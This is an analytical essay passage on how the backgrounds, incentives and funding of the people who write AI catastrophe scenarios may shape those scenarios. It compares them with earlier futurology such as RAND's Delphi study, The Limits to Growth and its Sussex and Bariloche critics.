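In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds a six-stage pattern in stories about the end of the world and applies it to AI. The last column below applies the pattern to the technician who makes a virus with a free AI model.

| Stage | Christian version | AI version | Technician's story |
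|---|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | A fallen world | Frail bodies and limited minds | Missing |
| Prophecy | The Book of Revelation | AI will free us from our bodies | Missing |
| Tribulation | Disasters and mass deception | Lost jobs and social upheaval | A pandemic |
| Existential risk | The struggle with the Antichrist | A superintelligence that does not share human values | Missing, since most people survive |
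| Intervention | The return of Christ | Researchers who make the AI safe | A vaccine from California |
| Utopia | A new heaven and a new earth | Abundance and digital immortality | Missing |

The technician's story matches only two stages of the pattern, so the pattern doesn't fit every AI catastrophe scenario. Thelot gets a full match partly by combining optimists with pessimists. The prophecy and the utopia come from optimists such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whereas in Thelot's own summary of the pessimists' scenario, the AI destroys everyone and nothing comes after.

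Thelot concludes that the similarities make the warnings less important for policy and more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties. This doesn't follow. Thelot's own examples of secular intervention include scientists who divert an asteroid at the last moment. A warning about a real asteroid could fit the pattern, and a government that ignored it for that reason would be making a terrible mistake.

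Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the world to end. This suggests a better argument, since it concerns how often such predictions come true. The argument is still weaker than it appears, because nobody would be alive to read a list that included a correct prediction of human extinction, and because most of the entries come from religious traditions rather than from evidence about a technology.

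Some fears of AI closely resemble religious ones. In 2010 a member of LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking, suggested that a benevolent superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned the topic and wrote that the post had psychologically damaged some readers. Other members compared the idea, known as Roko's Basilisk, to what they had heard about God in Sunday school.

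In the forum's 2016 survey, about 84 per cent of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only about 30 per cent came from families without any. Many members could therefore have learned the pattern as children and kept it after they lost their faith. They could also have reached it by reasoning about threats, without any religious influence. Comparing members from religious and secular families would help to decide between these explanations. If upbringing is responsible, the Basilisk should frighten those from religious families more.

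### The critics' own fears and interests

Other critics look for incentives rather than symbolism. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain and the online course company Coursera, lists several in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 letter in his newsletter The Batch. Companies can use fear to burden their competitors with regulation, impress investors, attract attention and present themselves as saviours. Others can sell help complying with the new rules. Ng also describes a process that could affect sincere people, in which someone gives a mild warning, receives praise, gives a stronger one, and then feels obliged to stay consistent with it.

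Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. If he is right about the dates, the leaders' present interests can't explain why they first came to believe this, though those interests could still affect how loudly they say it and which remedies they prefer. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further than Ng and calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the story started among philosophers and independent writers.

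Ng's list can also be applied to Ng himself. In a 2023 letter, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he worried that talk of extinction was scaring young people away from the field. His company teaches people AI, and in October 2025 he used The Batch to launch a paid membership for people who want to learn it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, he was still saying in September 2026 what he had told a US Senate forum in 2023. None of this makes him wrong. To his credit, in his 2024 letter he declares his support for open-source AI, admits that motives are hard to guess and recommends arguing about the substance. He did not quite follow that advice in 2026, when he called the warnings a PR wave meant to shape regulation.

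Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has a more obvious interest, since a slowdown in AI would probably reduce his company's sales. Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, reports that Huang accuses people who warn about AI of having hidden motives and puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0 per cent. Taken literally, that figure is worse than biased, because no evidence could change it. Bayes' rule updates the starting odds by multiplying them by a ratio that reflects the evidence, and zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero.

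Critics in the humanities have less money at stake, but their choice of harms also follows what they know. Chiang, a freelance writer, worries most about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. Cave and Dihal study how people portray AI, and the harms they describe begin with portrayals. Familiarity alone could explain this, as with the virologist who writes about viruses. Dihal's research has also received a grant from DeepMind Ethics & Society, part of Google's AI laboratory. A suspicious reader could argue either that Google benefits when academics discuss pictures of robots instead of its products, or that no company would willingly pay for accusations of racism, so the grant explains little.

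Critics who concentrate on present harms have a blind spot too, because a list of harms that have already happened will leave out any new kind of disaster. This holds even if Marcus (2026) is right to argue, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, that the constant focus on the end of the world has worsened the harms AI already causes.

Readers can suspect the motives of people who warn about AI and still take the warnings seriously. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) do both in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, which says that AI leaders' motives may be self-serving and that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The readings in this section are best treated as hypotheses about the people giving the warnings. Chiang noticed that the imagined machine behaves like a start-up, and a researcher could now count how many scenarios have such a machine. To test whether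 Silicon Valley is the reason, the researcher would need to compare these scenarios with those of authors who have never worked near it. If both groups imagined the same machine, that would count against Chiang's explanation, but the machine might be dangerous either way.

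## What earlier futurology shows: RAND, The Limits to Growth and the Latin American reply

People in different positions have written rival accounts of the same catastrophe before. In the early 1970s, teams in Massachusetts, Sussex and Argentina each used computer models to study whether the world economy was heading for collapse. They disagreed, and they published enough of their working for others to check it. Their ambition to forecast the whole world's future came from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that grew out of American military research in the Second World War.

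### The Delphi study

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer asked experts at RAND and elsewhere about the next 50 years of science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. No theory could predict these things, but governments were already making plans that depended on guesses about the distant future. Gordon and Helmer therefore thought someone should at least collect the guesses systematically.

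They used the Delphi method, which RAND traces to its own work in the late 1940s. The experts answer by post and never meet, which is supposed to stop the most eminent person in the room from deciding the answer. The science panel worked in four rounds about two months apart:

1. The experts listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could have within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer boiled the answers down to 49 items.
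2. Each expert estimated how likely each item was to arrive in each of several periods. From this Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which that expert gave it an even chance, then took the median and the range covering the middle half of the panel.
3. They announced a consensus on 10 items and invited objections. They picked 17 of the other 39 to pursue, reworded some of them, and asked anyone far from the majority to give a reason.
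4. They sent round the majority view with the minority's reasons and asked again.

One item was the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities.

| Round | Median year | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2050 | 1984 to 2050 |
| 3 | 2000 | 1980 to 2033 |
| 4 | 1983 | 1980 to 2000 |

The median moved 67 years in two rounds, even though the minority had argued that the research had barely begun and that the public would object. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they couldn't separate the effects of persuasion and of rewording the question. Across all the repeated questions, the middle range typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. This shows that the panelists moved closer to agreement, but they also agreed on some things that did not happen, such as a permanent base on the Moon by 1984.

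Of about 150 people approached, 82 replied at least once. RAND employed 35 of them and retained another seven as consultants, so just over half had a tie to the organisation running the study. Six were European.

The war panel thought that if a major war came, there was a 45 per cent chance that it would grow out of a political crisis, 37 per cent out of a smaller war, 11 per cent that it would start by inadvertence, and only 7 per cent that it would start with a surprise attack. If position shaped the threat, a panel like this might have been expected to think a Soviet surprise attack more likely.

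The panel's remedies look more like the product of an American defence institute. Its members proposed 42 ways to make war less likely, which Gordon and Helmer listed roughly in order of how desirable the panel found them. A build-up of Western conventional forces came first, and unilateral American steps towards disarmament came last, just below diplomatic recognition of communist China and East Germany. One proposal was to offer nuclear weapons to countries that supported "our stated national policies". But a permanent United Nations police force also ranked near the top, and strengthening the UN into a world government was in the top third. Without a second panel recruited elsewhere, nobody can separate the effect of who the panellists were from the effect of what they knew about deterrence.

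One panellist objected that publishing a forecast could change the outcome. Gordon and Helmer accepted that this might tempt an expert to answer for effect, but showed that an honest answer is still possible. Let f(x) be the chance of war once the public has heard that the chance is x. The forecaster needs a value for which f(x) = x. Suppose the chance is 30 per cent if people hear that there is no risk, and that each percentage point of announced risk makes governments careful enough to remove half a point. Then

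f(x) = 0.3 − 0.5x

and a forecaster who announces 20 per cent will be right. One who announces 40 per cent, to frighten people, will bring the chance down to 10 per cent. That forecast would be wrong and useful, which is awkward for anyone who later judges warnings by whether they came true.

Gordon and Helmer also conceded that relying on medians gave little weight to a lone expert with a strange opinion, who might turn out to be right. They wished they had included a panel on international relations.

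### Herman Kahn's wars

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn, who gave planners the word "scenario", set out a table of possible outcomes for the United States after a nuclear war. They ranged from 2 million dead and a year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. Kahn asked whether the survivors would envy the dead, and argued that with enough preparation most would not.

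The table contains the same kinds of choices as the story of the technician and his virus. Its dead are Americans, and its measure of recovery is economic. An author in Warsaw or Hiroshima could have accepted every number and still made a different table. Kahn's defenders could answer that he was advising the American government, which had to decide how many shelters to build.

His later career makes him hard to classify as a pessimist. In 1976 his Hudson Institute joined the debate over economic growth on the optimistic side, with a book arguing that humanity had always met its challenges and that the doomsayers had always been wrong. He could be pessimistic about war and optimistic about resources such as copper, so a general temperament explains little about his views.

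### One future or many

Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, describes a struggle in the 1960s over what forecasting was for. One side treated the future as something experts could study and governments could manage. Its members were connected through RAND, the Ford Foundation and the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anti-communist body of intellectuals whose links to the CIA became public in 1967. Soviet planners had their own version, *prognostik*, and some described its purpose in much the same terms as their American rivals. Beckert (2021), in *Intellectuals Melancholia*, adds that RAND's methods later spread to large companies, most famously Shell.

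The Ford Foundation's files contain a rare record of a funder judging a futurist. The foundation paid the French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel to run a project on the future of democratic institutions, partly as a liberal alternative to Marxist planning in poorer countries. De Jouvenel became more interested in the philosophy of conjecture, and officials complained that he had strayed. When the grant ran out in 1967, they did not renew it. This looks like a funder selecting which work to support, but de Jouvenel's turn to philosophy may have had little to do with the decision, since Andersson also cites a historian who thinks American interest in France cooled because Charles de Gaulle had pulled the country out of NATO's command the year before.

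The other side included Robert Jungk, a journalist who had fled the Nazis, and Johan Galtung, the Norwegian founder of peace research. Jungk went to a forecasting conference at Yale in the mid-1960s and told his German readers that the Americans were cowboys who might help cause the clash they were predicting. He and Galtung founded Mankind 2000. They claimed that governments, armed forces and large companies had ordered and paid for at least four-fifths of all work on the future, and that poor countries were learning to see the rich countries' present as their own future. Jungk's answer was the future workshop, where people who used a hospital or lived in a neighbourhood talked about what they feared and wanted.

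Their followers insisted on the plural, "futures", because a single future leaves nothing to choose. At a conference in Bucharest in 1972, a Communist Party representative objected to the plural.

Some of their complaints about RAND were unfair. Andersson reports that Delphi came to symbolise a science which estimated the probability of nuclear war without asking whether anyone wanted one. Gordon and Helmer had in fact called even a 20 per cent chance within 25 years "clearly intolerable", and had given the war panel the main task of finding ways to reduce it. Andersson makes a slip of her own here, writing that 25 per cent of the experts thought nuclear war highly probable. The figure in RAND's summary is the median panellist's estimate, a 25 per cent chance of a major war within 25 years. (Elsewhere Gordon and Helmer put it at 20.)

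The peace-minded futurists also had the problem they had identified. The World Futures Studies Federation, which grew out of Mankind 2000, spoke for humanity as a whole, but Andersson finds that it mainly reflected how European and American intellectuals saw the world. Despite the futurists' good intentions, the same kinds of people could attend the meetings as before.

### How World3 collapses

In June 1970 Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, a group of businessmen, scientists and officials worried about global problems. He sketched a model of the world on the flight home. His former student Dennis Meadows led a team that expanded it into a model called World3. In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues published the results as *The Limits to Growth*, which sold about 10 million copies.

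World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) likens the model to an oil refinery, in which valves control the flow between tanks. The level in any tank follows a simple rule:

new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

Births flow into the population and deaths flow out, at rates that depend on conditions elsewhere in the model. Life expectancy, for example, depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. Only 33 of the roughly 150 equations describe levels and flows. The others carry information between the parts and contain most of the complexity. The modellers also had to supply more than 400 numbers from what they knew of the real world.

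Population and industry grow by a percentage of themselves, so each year's increase is larger than the last, while the stock of minerals and fuel can only shrink. Pollution also does its damage some time after people build the factories. By the time scarcity or pollution slows growth, there are already more people and factories than the planet can support. Their numbers therefore fall instead of levelling off, which the modellers called "overshoot and collapse".

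The industrial sector illustrates the mechanism. *Malthus in, Malthus out?* (Julien and Freeman, 1974) reports that World3 assumes factories last 14 years on average, three units of industrial capital produce one unit of output a year, and people consume 43 per cent of this output. So 300 units of capital produce 100 units of output a year, of which people consume 43, while about 21 units of capital wear out. If farming and services take another 25 units of output, 32 are left for new factories, and industrial capital grows by about 11 units, or between 3 and 4 per cent.

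If the best ores run out, companies have to use more of their capital to dig up poorer ones. When mining ties up a third of all capital, the rest produces only 67 units. If the shares stay the same, new factories get 32 per cent of that, or 21 units, which just replaces what wears out. If the ores get any poorer, industry shrinks. Farms then get less fertiliser and machinery, food runs short and people die younger. In the full model the decline is even faster, because food shortages shift investment from industry to farming.

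In the standard run, which assumes no major change in policy, resources run out by the middle of the twenty-first century. Doubling the initial resources makes industry grow for longer, until pollution, rather than depletion, causes a collapse. The MIT team found that other improvements only delayed collapse. The team concluded that growth in population and industry had to stop soon. It warned that its graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year, though many readers took them that way.

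### The Sussex reruns

*The Limits to Growth* infuriated economists. Purvis, in a web article of the same title, collects some of the insults, including "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense" from Wilfred Beckerman of University College London. The full technical report came out only two years after the book, so most of the early reviewers attacked a model whose workings they had not seen.

Researchers at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit were better placed, because the Meadowses visited them in July 1972 and gave them technical reports (MacNeil, 2025, *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*). Within a year, 13 Sussex authors had published a book-length critique, which appeared outside Britain as *Models of Doom*.

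The Sussex researchers traced the model's numbers to their sources, sector by sector. Julien and Freeman, who examined industry, found that the ratio of three units of capital to one of output came from an American source, although other research had found ratios between two and eight even among the most industrialised countries. The division of investment between farms, factories and services came from data on 58 non-communist countries for one year, 1968. World3 applied these figures to the whole planet until 2100. Jhirad, Lowe and Strigini, three American scientists on the radical left, similarly complained in *The Limits to Capitalist Growth* (1975) that the model assumed the world would develop as the United States had.

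This is good evidence that the modellers' location affected their scenario, because anyone can trace the American number to its source. But it doesn't show why they used that number. They may have assumed that every country would naturally follow America's path, or they may have used the best statistics they could find. Julien and Freeman admit that the poor data were often not the MIT team's fault.

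Dennis Meadows calculated that if factories lasted 21 years instead of 14, the model's collapse would have come in 1970. Since no collapse had happened, he concluded that 14 was probably right. Julien and Freeman rightly thought this deserved more discussion. If longer-lasting factories make the model collapse by 1970, the fault may lie elsewhere in the model rather than in the factory lifetime.

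The Sussex group then reran World3 with several assumptions changed at once. They supposed that new technology would open up ocean resources, that goods would last longer, that people would recycle more, and that governments would control pollution and raise food production. In this run, the model's population kept growing until at least 2150.

They also ran one of the MIT models backwards to test whether it could reproduce the past, and got more people in 1880 than were alive in the 1970s. Meadows replied that running it backwards reverses causes and effects and so proves nothing. Two of the Sussex authors answered that a model with no element of chance should pass this test.

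Christopher Freeman called his opening chapter "Malthus with a Computer", after the English clergyman who argued in 1798 that population would always press against the food supply. He and Julien later used the phrase "Malthus in, Malthus out", a play on the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". They meant that modellers who choose pessimistic numbers can get only pessimistic results, and that a rigid model makes this worse.

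The MIT team replied in the reprinted book. They accused Sussex of attacking "the straw man of perfection" when governments had to act on the best models available. They argued that technology comes late and in jumps, and only when societies decide to pay for it, and they refused to treat it as a free and "miraculous force". They also pointed out, with some sarcasm, that exponential growth becomes possible once a modeller adds exponential technology.

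The arithmetic supports them on this last point, but much depended on how fast technology could reduce the resources needed per unit of output, which neither side knew. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent a year. If technology cuts the resources needed per unit by 3 per cent a year, total use hardly changes, because 1.03 × 0.97 is about 0.999. If it cuts them by only 1 per cent a year, total use doubles in about 35 years. Calling the first assumption wishful or the second gloomy would not help a critic find the actual rate.

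### Auditing both sides

The accusation about values applies equally to the Sussex unit. The unit studied science policy, and Freeman recommended research and development as an "insurance policy" against the limits. MacNeil traces how the unit later helped found innovation studies, and argues that its optimism became habitual throughout the field. MacNeil sympathizes with people who want to separate innovation from growth, as the word "toxic" in the title hints.

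Before Forrester modelled the world, he had modelled companies and explained their waves of hiring and firing as overshoot by managers who reacted too late. He then found overshoot in the world too. Each side therefore saw in the world what it had spent years studying elsewhere. We would expect this if familiarity shaped their conclusions, but also if both sides were right and the world contained overshoot as well as invention.

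Money explains less, because industrialists' interests would have fitted a call for faster growth just as well. Jhirad and colleagues point out that the Club of Rome's founder, Aurelio Peccei, ran a consulting firm affiliated with Fiat and Olivetti, and that the Volkswagen Foundation paid for the MIT study. Industrialists could gain from keeping the world as it was while they were on top, but they could also gain from selling more cars.

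Although Jhirad and colleagues shared little of the Club's politics, they thought it entirely possible that the models were reasonable first approximations of where capitalism was heading. They objected mainly to the remedies, which left capitalism in place.

The Sussex authors also disagreed among themselves. William Page defended the MIT team against the charge of prophecy, saying that they were describing what could happen if nobody acted. He also expected the team's population figures to prove too low, but MacNeil shows that they were too high. *The Limits to Growth* projected 7 billion people by 2002, when there were about 6.27 billion. RAND's population panel had erred the other way, with a median forecast of about 5.1 billion for 2000. The direction of these errors would have been hard to guess from who employed the forecasters.

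### The Latin American model

Before *The Limits to Growth* was published, a group of Latin Americans saw its model, World3, at a meeting in Rio de Janeiro and objected to it. They asked the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina to build another model. Amílcar Herrera, who led the project, wrote the group's explanation of its assumptions in 1974, and Bruckmann (1976) published it in *Latin American World Model*.

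Herrera's first premise was that the catastrophes in the other models had already happened to much of humanity. Almost two-thirds of people lived in misery, with hunger, early death, illiteracy and bad housing. He thought it made no sense to set priorities by waiting 80 or 100 years for pollution or scarcity to reach the great cities of the rich world.

This changes when the catastrophe comes and whom it hits, without disputing any of the MIT equations. World3 used world averages, so its figure for food per person could look adequate even during a famine in one region. Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel published a second Club of Rome model in 1974, which divided the world into ten regions. They warned of regional collapses that could come long before the middle of the twenty-first century.

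The Bariloche group went further and built a normative model. Its goal was a society that met everyone's basic needs for food, housing, health and education, and let everyone take part in decisions. The computer searched for the division of labour and capital between sectors that would raise life expectancy the most. *Catastrophe or new society?* (Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues, 1976) gives projections to 2060 of the growth and transfers of resources that this would take.

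| | MIT | Sussex | Bariloche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle | Finite resources and the build-up of pollution | Too little social and technical change | The distribution of power within and between countries |
| When catastrophe comes | Within about 100 years | Not inevitable, and perhaps postponed indefinitely | Already present for the poor |
| Role of technology | Late, costly and dependent on political choices | Continuous improvement | Useful or harmful depending on how societies use it |
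| Remedy | Stop the growth of population and industry | More research, and political and social change | Meet basic needs everywhere, while rich countries grow more slowly |

Herrera denied that the MIT team had been any more neutral. He argued that projecting present trends takes the existing order for granted, so the usual distinction between a projection and a normative model is false. He is partly right, because choosing to project present trends is a decision about what to study, and it can make other futures harder to see. But events can prove a projection wrong. If the MIT team says that food per person will fall under present policies and it rises under them, the team is mistaken. The Bariloche model sets out a goal, so it would not be refuted if governments never tried to meet everyone's basic needs.

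Herrera also argued from the origins of ideas more carefully than many critics of AI scenarios do. He said that Malthus's theory had suited Britain's ruling classes, and that the remedies then coming from rich countries suited rich countries. He still accepted that environmental deterioration could become a very serious problem, and used the argument about interests to explain why people had presented one remedy as the only one.

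Population is the clearest example. In the 1970s, according to American Scientist, Forrester recommended to a committee of the US Congress that countries curtail investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. Herrera held that the most rational way to slow it was to improve people's living conditions. An engineer in Massachusetts and a group in Argentina might well approach this problem differently, but they also disagreed about a question of fact, namely what makes people have fewer children. Birth rates have since fallen across most of the world as health, schooling and incomes improved, so the people closer to the poor countries had the better hypothesis.

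The Bariloche group also started from an assumption, that for the foreseeable future the main obstacles to human development were social and political, not physical. A Sussex-style critic could have asked what would happen to the plan if soils or fuels ran short. The group also had funding from outside the region. The Club of Rome paid for the feasibility study, and a Canadian government research agency paid for the rest. Herrera thanked both for complete academic freedom.

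### World3 against the data

By the 1990s critics were saying that the collapse had not happened. Purvis replies that they had misread the graph, because even the standard run continues smoothly into the first decades of the twenty-first century. The Australian researcher Graham Turner compared the runs with data for 1970 to 2000 and reported that the standard run matched closely.

The match barely changes the odds of a collapse, because population and industry would be growing up to 2000 both in the standard run and in a world that was never going to collapse. It does count against the claim that World3 could not even follow existing trends.

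Later comparisons have had the same difficulty. Gaya Herrington's 2021 update in the *Journal of Industrial Ecology* found that two runs fitted recent data best. One had doubled resources and ended in collapse from pollution, while the other had rapid technical progress and ended in a milder decline. The runs had only begun to separate, so it was too early to tell which was more accurate. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's numbers to fit newer data and still got overshoot and collapse, but they kept the model structure that the Sussex group had called too rigid.

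The arguments about values improved the modelling by leading people to try runs with faster technical change, with separate regions, and with basic needs as the goal, none of which had been in the standard run. But whether industry will collapse depends on quantities such as how fast technology reduces the need for scarce materials, and these can't be estimated from evidence about Forrester's or Freeman's outlook. Tracing the capital ratio to an American source gave modellers a reason to try other ratios, but finding the right one required measuring factories in other countries.

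## Who writes AI scenarios and who pays for them

Nobody has taken a census of the people who write AI catastrophe scenarios. The closest substitutes are surveys of effective altruists and AI safety researchers, two overlapping groups that produce many of the best-known scenarios. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and some conclude they should work on AI. AI safety researchers study how to stop advanced systems from causing harm. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that their small field has the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022.

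### Surveys of the community

*EA Survey 2024*, the main survey of effective altruists, had 2,078 respondents. About 69 per cent were men, 75 per cent were White, and the median age was 31. Seventy per cent leaned left politically and 4.5 per cent leaned right. Of those who named a university, almost 30 per cent had attended one of the world's top 25. Thirty-four per cent lived in the United States, 13.5 per cent in Britain and 32 per cent elsewhere in Europe. About 7 per cent lived in low- and middle-income countries, which have most of the world's population.

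About 40 per cent fewer people responded than in 2022. The organisers don't know how well the respondents represent the movement, and suspect that its less committed members are missing. Many effective altruists also work on other problems, such as global health.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers people who are more likely to write AI scenarios. It surveyed about 125 researchers in alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals people intend. Most were under 30, 84 per cent were men, and only four called themselves conservative. Nearly all of them found the survey through a post on the forum LessWrong, so it probably missed researchers who avoid the forum.

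Two surveys sampled more widely, but their participants were still mostly in North America and Europe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had a panel of 272 experts, 68 per cent of them men. Of the 211 with a recorded region, 91 were in North America, 76 in Europe and two in Africa. In proportion to world population, about 40 of the 211 would have been in Africa. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers, mainly attendees of one international conference; 47 per cent were in North America and 44 per cent in Europe.

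There is little evidence on whether these differences affect what people believe. Berg and colleagues report that men and women disagreed about the aims of alignment research, including whether it requires an engineering background, but if 84 per cent of the sample were men, at most about 20 women answered. *EA Survey 2024* found that effective altruists in different regions ranked the world's problems in much the same order. This is only weak evidence against a large effect of nationality, because people tend to join a movement whose priorities they already share, and someone in Lagos who thinks AI extinction is a rich country's worry would probably never see the survey.

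### How the field forms its beliefs

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how the AI safety community sustains itself. Typically, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and chooses a career to reduce AI risk. The student then gets a job building language models and spends evenings reading the same forums. According to the paper, the community builds itself and produces knowledge at the same time through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

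In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried backed a grant-maker called the FTX Future Fund. One of its competitions offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who substantially changed its estimates of AI risk in either direction, which suggests the fund wanted more than to have its fears confirmed. But the fund still chose the question, and entrants had to argue in probabilities, as it preferred. Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt before the competition closed.

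*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues to warn of an intellectual monoculture in a field that relies heavily on trust and reputation. The survey by Berg and colleagues suggests one way this could affect scenarios. In early 2024, most alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. An author who wanted to sound reasonable to colleagues might therefore have chosen an earlier date than either the author or those colleagues believed.

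A similar problem came up at the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting of people who work on such risks. Of the 59 participants who let the organisers publish their answers in February 2026, 43 wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. A critic from the field complained that the organisers had invited people who broadly agreed, given them memos by prominent members, and then polled them. The organisers replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the memos.

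*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer, argues that by building their own intellectual community outside the universities, AI safety researchers escaped academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Safety research has since opened up. At three leading machine-learning conferences, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had ties to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. But of the 2,328 safety papers at those conferences since 2019, only eight were mainly about strategy or forecasting. The newcomers mostly study how models work, so the older, more close-knit group may still be the one writing scenarios.

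### The TESCREAL thesis

The best-known account of this circle's origins comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism (using technology to overcome human limits), extropianism (an optimistic branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (expecting machine intelligence to transform everything), cosmism (spreading intelligence through space), rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism, and longtermism (giving priority to effects on the far future).

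DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, presents their 2024 paper as an answer to the question of why companies want to build artificial general intelligence at all. The paper traces the ambition back to eugenics, roughly as follows:

1. Eugenicists in Britain and America wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children.
2. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.
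3. In the 1990s the extropians hoped to improve humanity with technology instead. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote on their mailing list.
4. Bostrom and Yudkowsky then helped to create longtermism and rationalism, in which a superintelligent machine could bring either utopia or extinction.

James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the acronym lumps together philosophies that contradict each other. The disagreements are large. Kurzweil looks forward to merging with machines, Yudkowsky wants governments to stop companies from building them, and many effective altruists are more interested in malaria nets.

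The links between the founders are real. The label predicts that authors from all seven movements will treat artificial general intelligence as the event that decides humanity's future, but not whether they will write about paradise or extinction. A researcher could test this prediction by comparing their scenarios with those of outsiders, some of whom might treat AI as another product that makes a few companies rich.

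In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, as summarized by Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres also argue that a system with undefined uses cannot be built safely. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what will cross it, but nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do. The merit of this argument does not depend on Huxley's connections to eugenicists.

### The funders

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list for people seeking grants, gives a slightly higher figure for 2025 and compares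 it with other funders' figures. Many of the bulletin's numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another.

| Funder | Main source of money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | $35m | $30m |
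| Macroscopic | Its own funds and investments | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 per cent of the money that the *Bulletin* lists for 2025. A few of its employees therefore have great influence over who can work on AI risk full-time. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and one $10 million grant took 12 days from the first conversation.

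Most of this money pays for research, including $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution. Scenarios cost much less. The AI Futures Project (2025), which wrote *AI 2027*, reported a grant of $1.44 million from Tallinn's fund and another $3.05 million from private donors. Critics of the field usually have less. Gebru's institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society. Those foundations have priorities too, so any questions about the influence of Tallinn's money also apply to theirs.

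The records are good evidence of who can afford to write, but they can't show that money distorted a particular scenario. The AI Futures Project reported its grant in September 2025, five months after it published *AI 2027*, so that grant did not pay for the text. The authors might have written with such a grant in mind, or the fund might have rewarded people who already agreed with it. The records would look the same in either case. An auditor would need drafts from before and after the authors approached the fund to tell which happened.

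The records also leave out people who got no funding. Coefficient Giving says it turns down many proposals, even good ones, and the *Bulletin* says it usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications. A trade unionist with an idea for a scenario about warehouse workers may therefore not appear even among the rejected applicants.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product. Companies that hope to raise money at trillion-dollar valuations need their technology to seem extraordinarily powerful, and a technology that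 could end civilisation also seems capable of routine office work. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly describes artificial general intelligence as a term that companies made central to their marketing.

Other critics think the companies benefit in different ways. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, point out that extinction doesn't threaten anyone's present business model, because the profits continue as long as AI stays under control and lost profits wouldn't matter if everyone were dead. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres was growing.

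These critics may be right that companies benefit from warnings, but that wouldn't show that companies issue them for that reason. The benefit is also uncertain. Lennard reports that AI shares fell during the September warnings, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded yet, and share prices move for many reasons. Nvidia's Huang also profits from the AI boom, yet he dismisses the danger.

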